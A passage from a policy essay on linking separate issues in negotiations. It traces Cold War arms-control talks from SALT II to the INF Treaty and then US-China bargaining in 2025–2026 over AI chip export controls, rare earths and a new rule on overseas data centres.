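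The threat seems to have achieved little. Somalia withdrew from the Ogaden in March 1978 and the Ethiopians stopped at the border, as Vance had asked, but Washington had also sent an envoy to Ethiopia and pressed the Somalis to leave, and the Cubans stayed. Brzezinski later blamed the administration's passivity for what followed and wrote that "SALT lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden", but the talks had continued and produced a treaty. The State Department's historian concludes that Vance and Carter raised the intervention with Soviet officials several times and made relations worse by doing so.

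### A treaty on its merits

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), an association of scientists that lobbied for arms control, argued against linkage in April 1978. In *Linking SALT to Ethiopia or Unlinking It from Detente?*, its council called linkage a sign of weakness, because a government with a good response to an intervention uses it and only a government without one turns to a different issue. When Carter annoyed Moscow by writing to the dissident Andrei Sakharov, the Americans insisted that human rights and the SALT arms talks were separate, while the Soviets said that everything was connected.

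FAS also doubted that anyone would believe a threat to hold up SALT, because Washington wanted the agreement too. The same problem had weakened Nixon's threat. Kissinger had tried such linkage again in 1976, when he went to Moscow hoping to trade progress on SALT for the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola. Brezhnev told a reporter, "Angola is not my country." Kissinger said afterwards that he had known he had nothing to bargain with.

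FAS also criticized officials who said they were only predicting linkage. It thought such forecasts were self-fulfilling, because a national security adviser who says publicly that Ethiopia may lose the treaty votes gives senators a reason to withhold them. Georgi Arbatov, the leading Soviet specialist on the United States, made a similar point in an article that FAS reprinted. He wrote that the American government was not a passive victim of the political atmosphere, since it had more power than anyone to change it.

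Paul Warnke, Carter's arms-control director, offered a simpler test. The United States should sign an agreement if it improves American security, even if the Soviets behave badly elsewhere. Good Soviet behaviour is no reason to sign one that does not. In the terms used earlier, a treaty worth 2 more to the United States than no deal is still worth 2 more after Cuban troops land in Ethiopia.

Warnke's test assumes that conduct elsewhere does not change the value of the treaty, but it can, for example by giving evidence that the other side will cheat. Senator Henry Jackson, who had led the campaign to tie Soviet trade to emigration, asked whether any arrangement of trust with Moscow was possible. The administration answered that the treaty did not rest on trust. Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, whom some called a hard-liner, withheld his support until intelligence officials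 satisfied him that the United States would detect any militarily significant violation. He then endorsed the treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, while predicting that the Soviets would go on repressing dissidents and supporting radical movements abroad (*The SALT II Treaty*, 1979).

That answer works for missiles in silos, because satellites can count them. A government that sells AI chips on a promise of civilian use relies more on its judgement of the buyer, and the buyer's conduct in other fields is part of the evidence.

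The treaty's value also depends on whether it will last, and that is the realistic part of Brzezinski's case. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 senators who think Ethiopia is relevant to missile limits can defeat it even if the President disagrees.

As a remedy, FAS proposed cutting the link between SALT and détente, which Soviet leaders hoped the treaty would strengthen. Carter, it said, should tell Moscow that he wanted the missile limits in any case, but that Soviet actions in Ethiopia prevented him from presenting them as a new beginning. He should then have the treaty signed and ratified in a businesslike way, "without bear hugs or summits". This threat was more believable, because the United States would lose nothing by ratifying the treaty coolly. The approach might also have won over conservatives, who often worried less about the details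 of the treaty than about the friendliness that would come with it.

### The Senate and the brigade in Cuba

Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty at a summit in Vienna in June 1979 and embraced afterwards. In the speeches and statements collected in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* (1979), the State Department called the treaty the foundation for "a more enduring political relationship" and Carter spoke of increased friendship, but Brzezinski said that the treaty stood on its own merits. The administration was using both arguments, and the first was a kind of linkage. Senators asked to vote for the treaty because it would improve relations could reasonably vote against it when relations got worse.

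Many objections to the SALT II treaty had nothing to do with Soviet conduct elsewhere. Paul Nitze, a former arms negotiator, thought the limits were too high and covered the wrong things. Edward Rowny, a retired general, testified that the treaty would leave the United States unable to maintain parity. Others wanted more military spending, and the administration prepared to ask for an additional $4 billion. By August, according to Time's *The Storm over Cuba*, sentiment in the Senate was moving in the treaty's favour.

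Frank Church, the Idaho Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, opened the hearing on 25 July by saying that senators could judge the SALT treaty without judging the Soviet Union. On 30 August he announced that a Soviet combat brigade was stationed in Cuba, and soon afterwards he said that the Senate was unlikely to approve the treaty while the brigade remained there. Church faced a strong conservative opponent in the next year's election. Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, had always rejected the claim that SALT and Soviet conduct were separate, and said with satisfaction that now "there is linkage".

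The Soviet brigade in Cuba had 2,000 to 3,000 soldiers, had no ships or aircraft to transport them, and broke no agreement. Vance nevertheless said he would not be satisfied with the status quo, and Carter called it unacceptable. They had little to bargain with except the SALT treaty, which they wanted. Moscow refused to withdraw the unit. An American intelligence review then found that it had been in Cuba for 17 years, according to *As in ‘79, Treaty Foes Resort to Red Herrings*, a 1987 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times. By the same account, hearings on the brigade displaced the SALT hearings for a month, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Robert Byrd, was still looking for time to debate the treaty when Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979.

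Moscow caused some of the delay itself. Oyos writes that when the United States recognised the People's Republic of China in December 1978, Soviet leaders showed their displeasure by postponing the summit at which they were to sign SALT II. This counter-linkage delayed the treaty by three or four months. If the Senate had received it in the spring of 1979, it might have voted before anyone had heard of the brigade.

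### Afghanistan

On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to put off the Senate debate on the SALT II treaty. According to the White House (1980), Carter still believed that ratification was in the national security interest, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made considering the treaty "inappropriate at this time". He did not withdraw it. A letter to the British Prime Minister, apparently from Carter and held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, says this was because the West would benefit from ratification. The Christian Science Monitor's *Delay on SALT* gave more political reasons. Carter could not get a two-thirds vote amid the outrage over the invasion, and withdrawing the treaty would have been an admission of defeat in an election year.

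Carter had accepted Warnke's argument, calling it a delusion to think that rejecting SALT would make the Soviets more restrained elsewhere, but he still lost the treaty. Supporters of linkage can answer that he could no longer act on this belief once Soviet tanks were in Kabul.

SALT II might have failed even without the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Rowny, who opposed the treaty, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water for several months", though Oyos judges that the outcome had become too close to call. If Rowny was right, the treaty's weakness may also have removed a reason for Soviet caution. Time's *To Rebuild the Image* reports that Soviet officials later said privately that the decision to invade had been easier because the treaty already seemed doomed in the Senate. They had an interest in blaming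 Washington, but their reasoning is sound, because a government that expects to lose a benefit anyway has no reason to behave well to keep it.

Even without a vote, both governments said they would keep to the main limits, and they broadly did so for years. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against the treaty, kept to them until 1986. The limits outlasted the quarrel because neither government needed the other's public approval or a Senate majority to observe them, and each could see whether the other was doing the same. A President who wanted to protect a chip agreement from a crisis elsewhere might prefer a similar arrangement, in which each side announces its own policy and follows it as long as the other does, although the next President could drop it without anyone's approval.

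### Shultz's argument

Reagan came to office in 1981 favouring explicit linkage, in which Moscow would have to make a concession in return for each American one. In practice he was less strict. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing all 269 people on board, Reagan denounced the attack but still sent his negotiators back to the arms talks in Geneva. In November the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles because the first new American missiles had arrived in West Germany, and in December Moscow refused to set a date for resuming the separate talks on long-range weapons.

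Secretary of State George Shultz, explaining the administration's thinking in a speech in Los Angeles in October 1984, accepted that Soviet conduct in one field inevitably affects the rest of the relationship. But he argued that the United States should negotiate only where it expected to benefit and, if it had judged the benefits realistically, should break off talks only in exceptional circumstances. Strict linkage, he said, would hand the initiative to Moscow, because each Soviet misdeed would force the Americans to give up something they wanted. He thought measures aimed directly at the misdeeds would work better.

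The last part distinguishes Shultz's position from Warnke's and answers the complaint that separating the issues means indifference. The Reagan administration armed the Afghan rebels, and from 1986 supplied them with portable Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, while it negotiated with Moscow over nuclear arms. Senators who wanted the Soviets to face consequences for the invasion could see that this was happening.

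### Reykjavik and the missile treaty

The next obstacle was a link between missiles and missile defence. In January 1985 Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to start new talks on long-range missiles, intermediate-range missiles and defence in space, and to resolve all three "in their interrelationship". Moscow wanted that phrase because of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles, partly in space.

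Reagan met the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Reykjavik in October 1986. Over two days they came close to agreeing to halve their long-range nuclear weapons within five years and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe, leaving each side 100 warheads on such missiles elsewhere. They even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev offered all this as a package, on the condition that the United States confine SDI research and testing to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and they went home with nothing signed.

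Fifteen years earlier, the Nixon administration had refused to limit missile defences unless Moscow also limited offensive missiles, and Moscow had agreed. Gorbachev's link was just as substantive, because a country with missile defences has less to fear from a rival's remaining missiles. But Nixon's negotiators had been willing to trade their defensive system away, while Reagan saw SDI as a way to end the threat of nuclear war and would not give it up for anything Gorbachev offered. Adding one issue turned a package that both sides wanted into one that Washington rejected, as in the invented example where investment rules spoiled an exchange of chips for rare earths.

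On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would seek a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. Several people had urged him to do so. Sakharov, whom he had just released from internal exile, told a forum in Moscow that SDI would never work against a determined opponent and that the Soviet Union should stop making other agreements wait for it. Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, argued for negotiating the issues separately in a memorandum three days before the announcement.

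Gorbachev gave up little by agreeing to a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Four months of insisting on the package had not moved Reagan, and Congress was already cutting the money for SDI. Of the issues in the package, intermediate-range missiles also had the least to do with SDI, which the Americans designed mainly to stop long-range missiles. He gained a lot, because a treaty would remove the Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes.

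In October 1987, with the text almost finished, Gorbachev again tried to use the treaty as leverage. He told Shultz in Moscow that he would not set a date for a Washington summit without progress on SDI. Reagan did not give way, and Gorbachev dropped the condition within about a week. The two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of which were Soviet.

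As the Senate prepared to consider the INF Treaty, the Los Angeles Times article warned that opponents were repeating the tactics of 1979. Leaks had revealed Soviet missile tests near Hawaii and two 15-year-old installations that, according to Senator Jesse Helms, broke an earlier treaty. This time the Senate approved the treaty, by 93 votes to 5, in May 1988. Reagan's record made it hard to accuse him of softness, and the treaty let inspectors visit missile sites, which reduced the need for trust. Relations were also improving, and Soviet troops had started to leave Afghanistan that month. The INF Treaty shows that two governments can separate linked issues, but no crisis like the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan ever tested it.

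Agreement on long-range weapons took longer because Moscow kept it tied to missile defence until September 1989. By then Reagan had left office and SDI had shrunk, so a Soviet leader could drop the link without much fear of American missile defences. The two governments signed a treaty reducing long-range weapons in July 1991.

### Suspended talks with China

American officials also tried to keep some subjects separate in relations with China. In January 2021 John Kerry, President Joe Biden's climate envoy, called climate a "standalone" issue and said that the United States would not trade its other concerns for progress on it. Chinese officials rejected both positions. When Kerry visited China that September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that Washington wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert as well.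 He said climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship.

China acted on Wang's warning after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Within days, Beijing cancelled two sets of regular defence talks and a planned call between senior commanders, and suspended climate talks and cooperation against crime, illegal migration and drugs. Some of these exchanges also served China's interests, because the Chinese and American militaries operate close to each other in the Western Pacific and a collision would endanger both.

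How long Beijing suspended each set of talks depended on what it could get for resuming them. Climate talks resumed after Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Bali in November 2022. Military and drug talks remained suspended until the two leaders met again in California a year later. In June 2023 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to meet his Chinese counterpart, Li Shangfu, at a conference in Singapore. Beijing declined, citing the sanctions that Washington had imposed on Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons. Austin regained contact with a Chinese counterpart only after Beijing had removed Li from office for other reasons.

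Beijing had also complained that American export controls on a police forensic institute in China made cooperation against drugs impossible. The Commerce Department took the institute off its Entity List the day after the California summit, where China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The administration that refused to negotiate over chip controls had relaxed another export control to restart talks that China had suspended over Taiwan. The concession was minor, and fentanyl was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. But it gave Beijing a reason to think that it can suspend talks and then win concessions for resuming them.

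Nuclear arms control followed the same pattern. In November 2023 American and Chinese officials held their first such talks in years. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had suspended discussions on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. A State Department spokesman compared this with Russia's conduct. In February 2023 Russia had suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, citing American support for Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits.

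American officials argued that both powers need arms-control talks most when relations are bad, which was also the argument for SALT in 1969. But China's nuclear arsenal is much smaller than America's, and China has long said that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. To Beijing, the talks therefore looked like a concession it could grant Washington. Hotlines and rules for encounters at sea raise a similar problem, because some Chinese strategists think these measures encourage more American patrols near China by making them safer.

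### When separation is possible

A government can keep an issue separate from other disputes only if the other side agrees. Kerry said climate was separate, but Wang said it was connected, and Wang's view prevailed because either side can stop attending meetings. In 1987 both leaders wanted the missile treaty for its own sake, but Gorbachev could have kept tying it to limits on SDI for as long as he liked. The talks moved only when he decided that a treaty without those limits was better than none.

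Leaders can agree on a deal and still lose it if someone with the power to block it wants to use it for another purpose. Carter and Brezhnev both wanted SALT II, but Jackson and Baker did not share their view of its value, and Church needed to look tough to voters in Idaho. Members of Congress with strong views on Taiwan and China's military could block a chip agreement in the same way.

A government has the most reason to link separate issues when it feels short of other means of pressure. Beijing could not prevent Pelosi's visit or the arms sales, so it stopped talks that Washington valued. The Carter administration had no good answer to Cuban troops in Ethiopia, and some of its officials looked to the SALT arms talks for leverage. A government is more likely to leave an agreement alone if it can respond to a provocation in the area where it occurred, as Reagan did by arming the Afghan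 rebels.

An issue is hardest to keep separate from other disputes when one side is already using it as leverage. Since 2025 Washington has treated chips as something to trade, so it cannot easily ask Beijing to keep a chip agreement out of a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. It has a better chance with subjects that neither government has tried to trade for concessions, which may include AI safety if negotiators do not make talks about it conditional on chips.

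## Chips for rare earths: how China answered with linkage of its own

China linked minerals to chips before the United States was willing to bargain with chips. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment. China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Biden's officials still refused to bargain, so both sets of restrictions stayed in force. From April 2025 each government added new restrictions, and this time both were willing to trade them away.

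### Tariffs, magnets and the H20

On 2 April 2025 Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world. Two days later China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The rule applied to buyers in every country, but Chinese officials could delay approval of American orders. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip in China, citing a risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia expected the decision to cost it $5.5 billion. Within days American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 per cent, and Chinese tariffs on American goods had reached 125 per cent.

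China's rare earth restrictions did damage much faster than the US chip restrictions. A carmaker without magnets has to stop its assembly line within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for about a week that May for lack of them. A Chinese AI company that cannot buy new chips can keep using the ones it has, and it is hard for outsiders to tell how much its next model is delayed. Washington therefore had more reason than Beijing to reach a deal quickly.

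In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to cut tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days. China also promised to suspend the measures it had taken against the United States since 2 April, which American officials understood to include rare-earth licensing. American export controls were not part of the negotiations, according to TTNews' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* (June 2025). Magnets still arrived slowly, and Beijing complained about the Commerce Department's warning against Huawei's Ascend chips.

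### Restrictions made to be traded

After weeks of accusing Beijing of breaking its Geneva promises, the Trump administration restricted exports of chip-design software, jet-engine parts, chemicals and nuclear materials, and began revoking the visas of Chinese students. The Commerce Department told the software companies that their shipments posed an "unacceptable risk" of military use. It gave a similar reason for restricting ethane, a component of natural gas, and loaded tankers sat idle in American ports. In some cases the department did not tell the agencies that normally help make such decisions. According to TTNews, none of these measures seemed meant to last.

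When negotiators met again in London in June, the Americans were offering to restore access to goods that Chinese customers could buy in April. In return, they wanted China to approve export licences for rare earths and magnets quickly. Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, said the talks were meant to secure "full compliance" with the Geneva deal. Lutnick said the United States was strong enough to "annoy you back equally". Trump announced afterwards that China would supply the magnets up front. His officials were prepared to lift at least some of the new curbs if China delivered, and to tighten controls on jet-engine parts or Huawei if it did not.

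Each government was hurting its own exporters to get something from the other, which Oye would call extortion. Responding with the same tactic can still be a sensible defence. Without the May restrictions, Washington might have had to give up something it valued more to get the magnets. Opponents of concessions in Washington were relieved that the ban on Nvidia's best chips had stayed out of the London talks.

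The tactic had drawbacks. BIS had told companies that design software endangered national security, then dropped the objection about six weeks later, so companies and allies have less reason to believe the next such letter. The truce also made officials hesitate over measures they wanted for other reasons, including sanctions on Chinese technology companies and a rule extending the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies. They argued over how to time these measures without upsetting the talks.

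Beijing had long asked Washington to discuss export controls in trade talks, and now Washington had done so. There was a precedent in 2018, when Trump lifted a ban on sales to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE at Xi's request. Geoffrey Gertz, a former National Security Council official, thought the particular controls mattered less than the fact that the United States had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls". He predicted that China and other countries would keep pushing.

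### Did the H20 pay for magnets?

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government would grant licences for the H20 after all. Lutnick then said the administration had made the chip part of the deal on magnets, and Bessent said it had used the ban as leverage in the Geneva and London talks.

This is hard to reconcile with what officials and reporters had said a month earlier. TTNews reported that negotiators in London left out the ban on high-end chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was urging the administration to reverse it. Bessent himself ruled out such a trade in Senate testimony in June. According to Chinese customs figures, magnet shipments to the United States also rose more than sevenfold between May and June, from a very low level, before anyone announced the change on the H20.

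The negotiators may have agreed on the H20 privately, in which case Bessent's testimony was misleading but the United States did get something for the chip. Or the administration may have approved the sales for other reasons, such as Nvidia's lobbying, and only later described them as part of the trade deal. China would then have received the H20 without giving up anything beyond what it had already agreed to. The public evidence fits the second account better, though it doesn't rule out a private promise.

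Chinese officials did not act as if they had just bargained for access to the H20. At the end of July, regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and they went on to discourage companies from buying it.

### The truce in South Korea

The rule on subsidiaries came out on 29 September 2025. China answered on 9 October with far wider controls on rare earths. They covered more metals, and from December they would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. The requirement closely copied the American foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an additional tariff of 100 per cent.

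He and Xi settled the dispute in South Korea on 30 October. China paused the October controls for a year and suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. The United States paused the subsidiaries rule for a year and halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl. China kept the licensing system of April 2025, so it could still slow deliveries of the seven original rare earths.

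In this exchange, Washington gave up a rule that widened its blacklist, and Beijing gave up one it had written largely in reply. AI chips were not part of the deal. Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December, more than a month after the truce, and Beijing announced no concession in return.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. Their meetings in Beijing in May and Washington in September produced a joint Board of Trade, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two leaders also agreed to communicate better about the risks of AI.

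Greer said after the Beijing talks that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. The Washington meeting did not change China's hold on critical minerals. Desrochers, Kine and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Trump's do-no-harm summit with Xi* that the meeting had gained the White House time and little else. Soon after Xi landed, Bessent announced that the truce would be extended until well after the American midterm elections.

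The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted about an hour. Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers. Xi met him at the airport, an honour he had not given any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The summit brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The broadest new chip restriction of Trump's second term came into force on the day of the meeting.

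### The rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies can use chips without importing them, for example by renting compute from a data centre in Malaysia and sending their work there over the internet. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left this route open to see what Chinese companies were doing, preserve business for American cloud providers and keep some leverage in reserve.

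BIS used that reserve on 16 November, when it filed a rule that BIS (2026) described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Morrison Foerster explains that a company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay under the threshold by splitting its chips across sites.

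Exporters also need licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their chips made in foreign factories. BIS skipped the usual advance consultation by issuing an interim final rule, which agencies often reserve for emergencies (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

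A few weeks earlier, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, had estimated China's access to compute. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) gives the institute's figures in H100-equivalents, which convert different chips into the number of H100s with the same processing power. China had access to 4.6 million in October 2026 and would have 8.8 million in 2027. Compute rented abroad would grow from 1 million to 2.8 million, nearly a third of the 2027 total. Smuggled chips would supply another 7 per cent, or about 600,000. Full enforcement against both routes would remove nearly two-fifths of the compute the institute expected China to have.

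The smuggling figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI, a research group, ran simulations based on indictments and press investigations and estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Enforcement will also have gaps. A Chinese company can still rent chips below the threshold, and the Carnegie Endowment points out that BIS has few ways to control remote access to data centres inside the United States, because selling chips to an American company at home is not an export.

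### Beijing's reply

China first protested the rule. On 17 November the foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings the two sides had reached, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry warned that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", in a statement carried by Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

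In making these complaints, Beijing treats the leaders' understandings in the truce as a promise not to add new technology controls. Washington does not share that reading. American officials had said that chip controls did not come up in Beijing in May, and they evidently felt free to add some in November. Nixon and Brezhnev left a similar ambiguity in 1972, when they agreed on principles without settling which conduct would violate them.

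China could have retaliated almost at once by letting its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony export ban lapse on 27 November. On 23 November America's Commerce Department gave it another reason to do so by adding seven South-East Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The next day China extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported. The same announcement kept stricter checks on graphite on hold. A separate ban on selling such materials to American military users remained in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

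Chinese and American specialists explained this restraint differently. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry's academy, told The Straits Times that Beijing was being patient while American agencies worked out what they wanted, and that it had many options left. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had been encouraged by Trump's support for Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over his ties to an alleged Chinese spy and then returned. But China had probably planned the extension before Huang returned. Xi also has domestic reasons to want calm, as he is preparing for the 2027 Communist Party congress, where he is likely to seek a fourth term.

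Zhao Minghao, of Fudan University in Shanghai, denied that China was rewarding anyone. He said Beijing was compartmentalising, keeping the dispute over AI chips separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". This is only partly compartmentalisation, because Beijing has kept the link between chip rules and mineral exports, though it has chosen not to use it yet.

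The short extension supports Zhao's reading. China suspended the ban for a year in 2025 but for only two months this time. The tariff truce and the pause on the October rare-earth controls expire on 10 January, the mineral suspension on 27 January, and the grace period for existing data centres in mid-February. Beijing will therefore have to decide on the minerals before it knows how strictly BIS will apply the rule to data centres that Chinese companies already use.

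Trump and Xi are due to meet again before any of those dates, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that American planners had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it as a setting for the two leaders' meeting. Alicia Garcia Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the bank Natixis, said that Chinese officials had to "negotiate night and day" with friendly members of Trump's team before then. She said in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that what China most needs is an end to the "spiral of additional export controls". Washington has been answering a different request, for licences to buy particular chips, but a promise of no new controls would be worth more to Beijing than any one licence.

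### What each side had before and after

Whether the bargain favoured Washington depends on the baseline. The United States gained a great deal compared with May 2025, when American factories were short of magnets, but the gain is less clear if the baseline is its position before April 2025.

| Item | Before April 2025 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 chips for China | No licence needed | Licence needed |
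| H200 chips for China | Presumption of denial | Licences granted, very few deliveries |
| Chip-design software for China | On sale | On sale |
| American chips in overseas data centres | Chinese companies could rent them | Licence needed above a threshold |
| Seven rare earths and magnets for the US | No special licence | Licence needed |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | Ban in force | Ban suspended until 27 January 2027 |

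The exchange of 2025 mostly returned to each side what it had before. Compared with March 2025, the United States gained no new right to magnets and China gained no new right to the H20. The United States regained access to gallium, germanium and antimony, but only until the suspension ends in January 2027. China's lasting gain is its licensing system for rare earths, which lets officials slow the supply again without writing a new rule.

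Defenders of the bargain can fairly reply that the United States could no longer keep to its earlier position. Once China had shown that it would withhold magnets, the United States needed them back quickly, and it got them by allowing sales of a weakened chip that Nvidia had sold legally until April. The alternative was to let factories close to defend a restriction only a few weeks old. By the end of 2026 the truce had held through a year of quarrels, including one over the November rule, and a Chinese airline had ordered 50 Boeing jets.

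That defence works well for the summer of 2025, though critics can point out that China adopted its licences in response to Trump's tariffs. It is weaker over the longer term. The Straits Times wrote that Beijing's controls had "helped pressure Washington to back down", and two summits later Washington had still made no breakthrough on minerals. The value of the truce depends on whether American manufacturers use the time it has given them to find other suppliers.

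### Chips that China did not want

Critics of the H200 decision argued that Washington had given up its advantage for very little. Burnham (2025) went further in *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, writing that China did not even want the chips. He attributed the decision to a growing American fear of losing trade, which let Beijing apply pressure without making threats.

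Events have largely supported his view of demand. According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. In July 2026 an American trade official said that very few had reached China, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them. If every company had bought its full allowance, China would have gained about 750,000 chips, equal to roughly a sixth of the compute it had in October.

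Burnham's argument partly weakens the complaint that the United States gave away too much, because chips that never arrive do not help the Chinese military. He expected the H200 to make no fundamental difference to China's computing power. The Institute for Progress (IFP) had disagreed, calculating that the chip was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than anything Chinese companies could make. Both can be right, since Beijing may refuse a chip that its companies would find very useful if it wants them to buy from Huawei.

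But the refusal matters for a negotiator. Until November 2026, the United States was approving chips that Beijing would not let Chinese companies import, while leaving those companies free to rent the equivalent of a million H100s abroad. In the earlier formula, r, the probability that China gets the compute without a deal, was therefore close to 1 for rented chips. The November rule lowers r. If BIS enforces the rule, Washington will for the first time be able to offer something that Beijing would miss. However, the rule's official purpose is security, and trading it away would repeat the mistake of 2025.

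### Are the controls a weak bargaining chip?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that access to hardware is worth less than the last two US administrations assumed. Smugglers get chips through third countries. Developers have also learned to get more out of each chip, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it matched much of the performance of American models at far lower cost. And a country can gain more by spreading smaller models through its economy than by training the largest one. The paper adds that Washington's frequent policy changes leave the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan unable to plan.

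Estimates from the Institute for Progress give this case some support. It puts the American advantage in training compute at about 16 to 1, but the best Chinese models only about six and a half months behind. The gap is this small partly because of distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one, sometimes another company's. A concession is worth less if it delays a rival by months rather than years.

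The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* has the best evidence on the other side. Even if Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027, their total computing power would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, under 4 per cent, is close to the Council's. Huawei has since brought forward a new training chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, but a shortage of fast memory limits how many it can make. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls restrict Chinese companies' compute. Those companies are also renting many American chips, which they would not be doing if China could manage without them.

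The two arguments mostly address different questions. Chatham House shows that the controls cannot keep China from building capable AI, and the Council shows that China will be short of compute for years. That shortage is enough to make chip access valuable in a negotiation. If Chatham House is right that the advantage will fade, a government willing to trade it should do so before Chinese factories catch up. Chatham House itself recommends adding other layers of control, such as checks on who is using advanced systems through the cloud, and the November rule is a step in that direction.

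The United States would give up a great deal by bargaining if those factories expand slowly, but fairly little if they expand quickly. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. Under a transactional policy that lets Chinese companies rent compute through the big American cloud providers, the American total would be five times China's by 2030, or three times if China succeeds in expanding its own production. Under strict enforcement, with no H200 sales, it would be 17 times China's if Chinese production grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly.

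Goujon and Reynolds think fear of Chinese retaliation and rivalry among Trump's advisers will keep Washington from committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance. Trump gave an example of this fear on 16 November, when he suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, China's hold over minerals led Washington to delay action against a suspected smuggler of AI chips before Beijing had made any threat on the company's behalf.

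## What happens when chip access has a price

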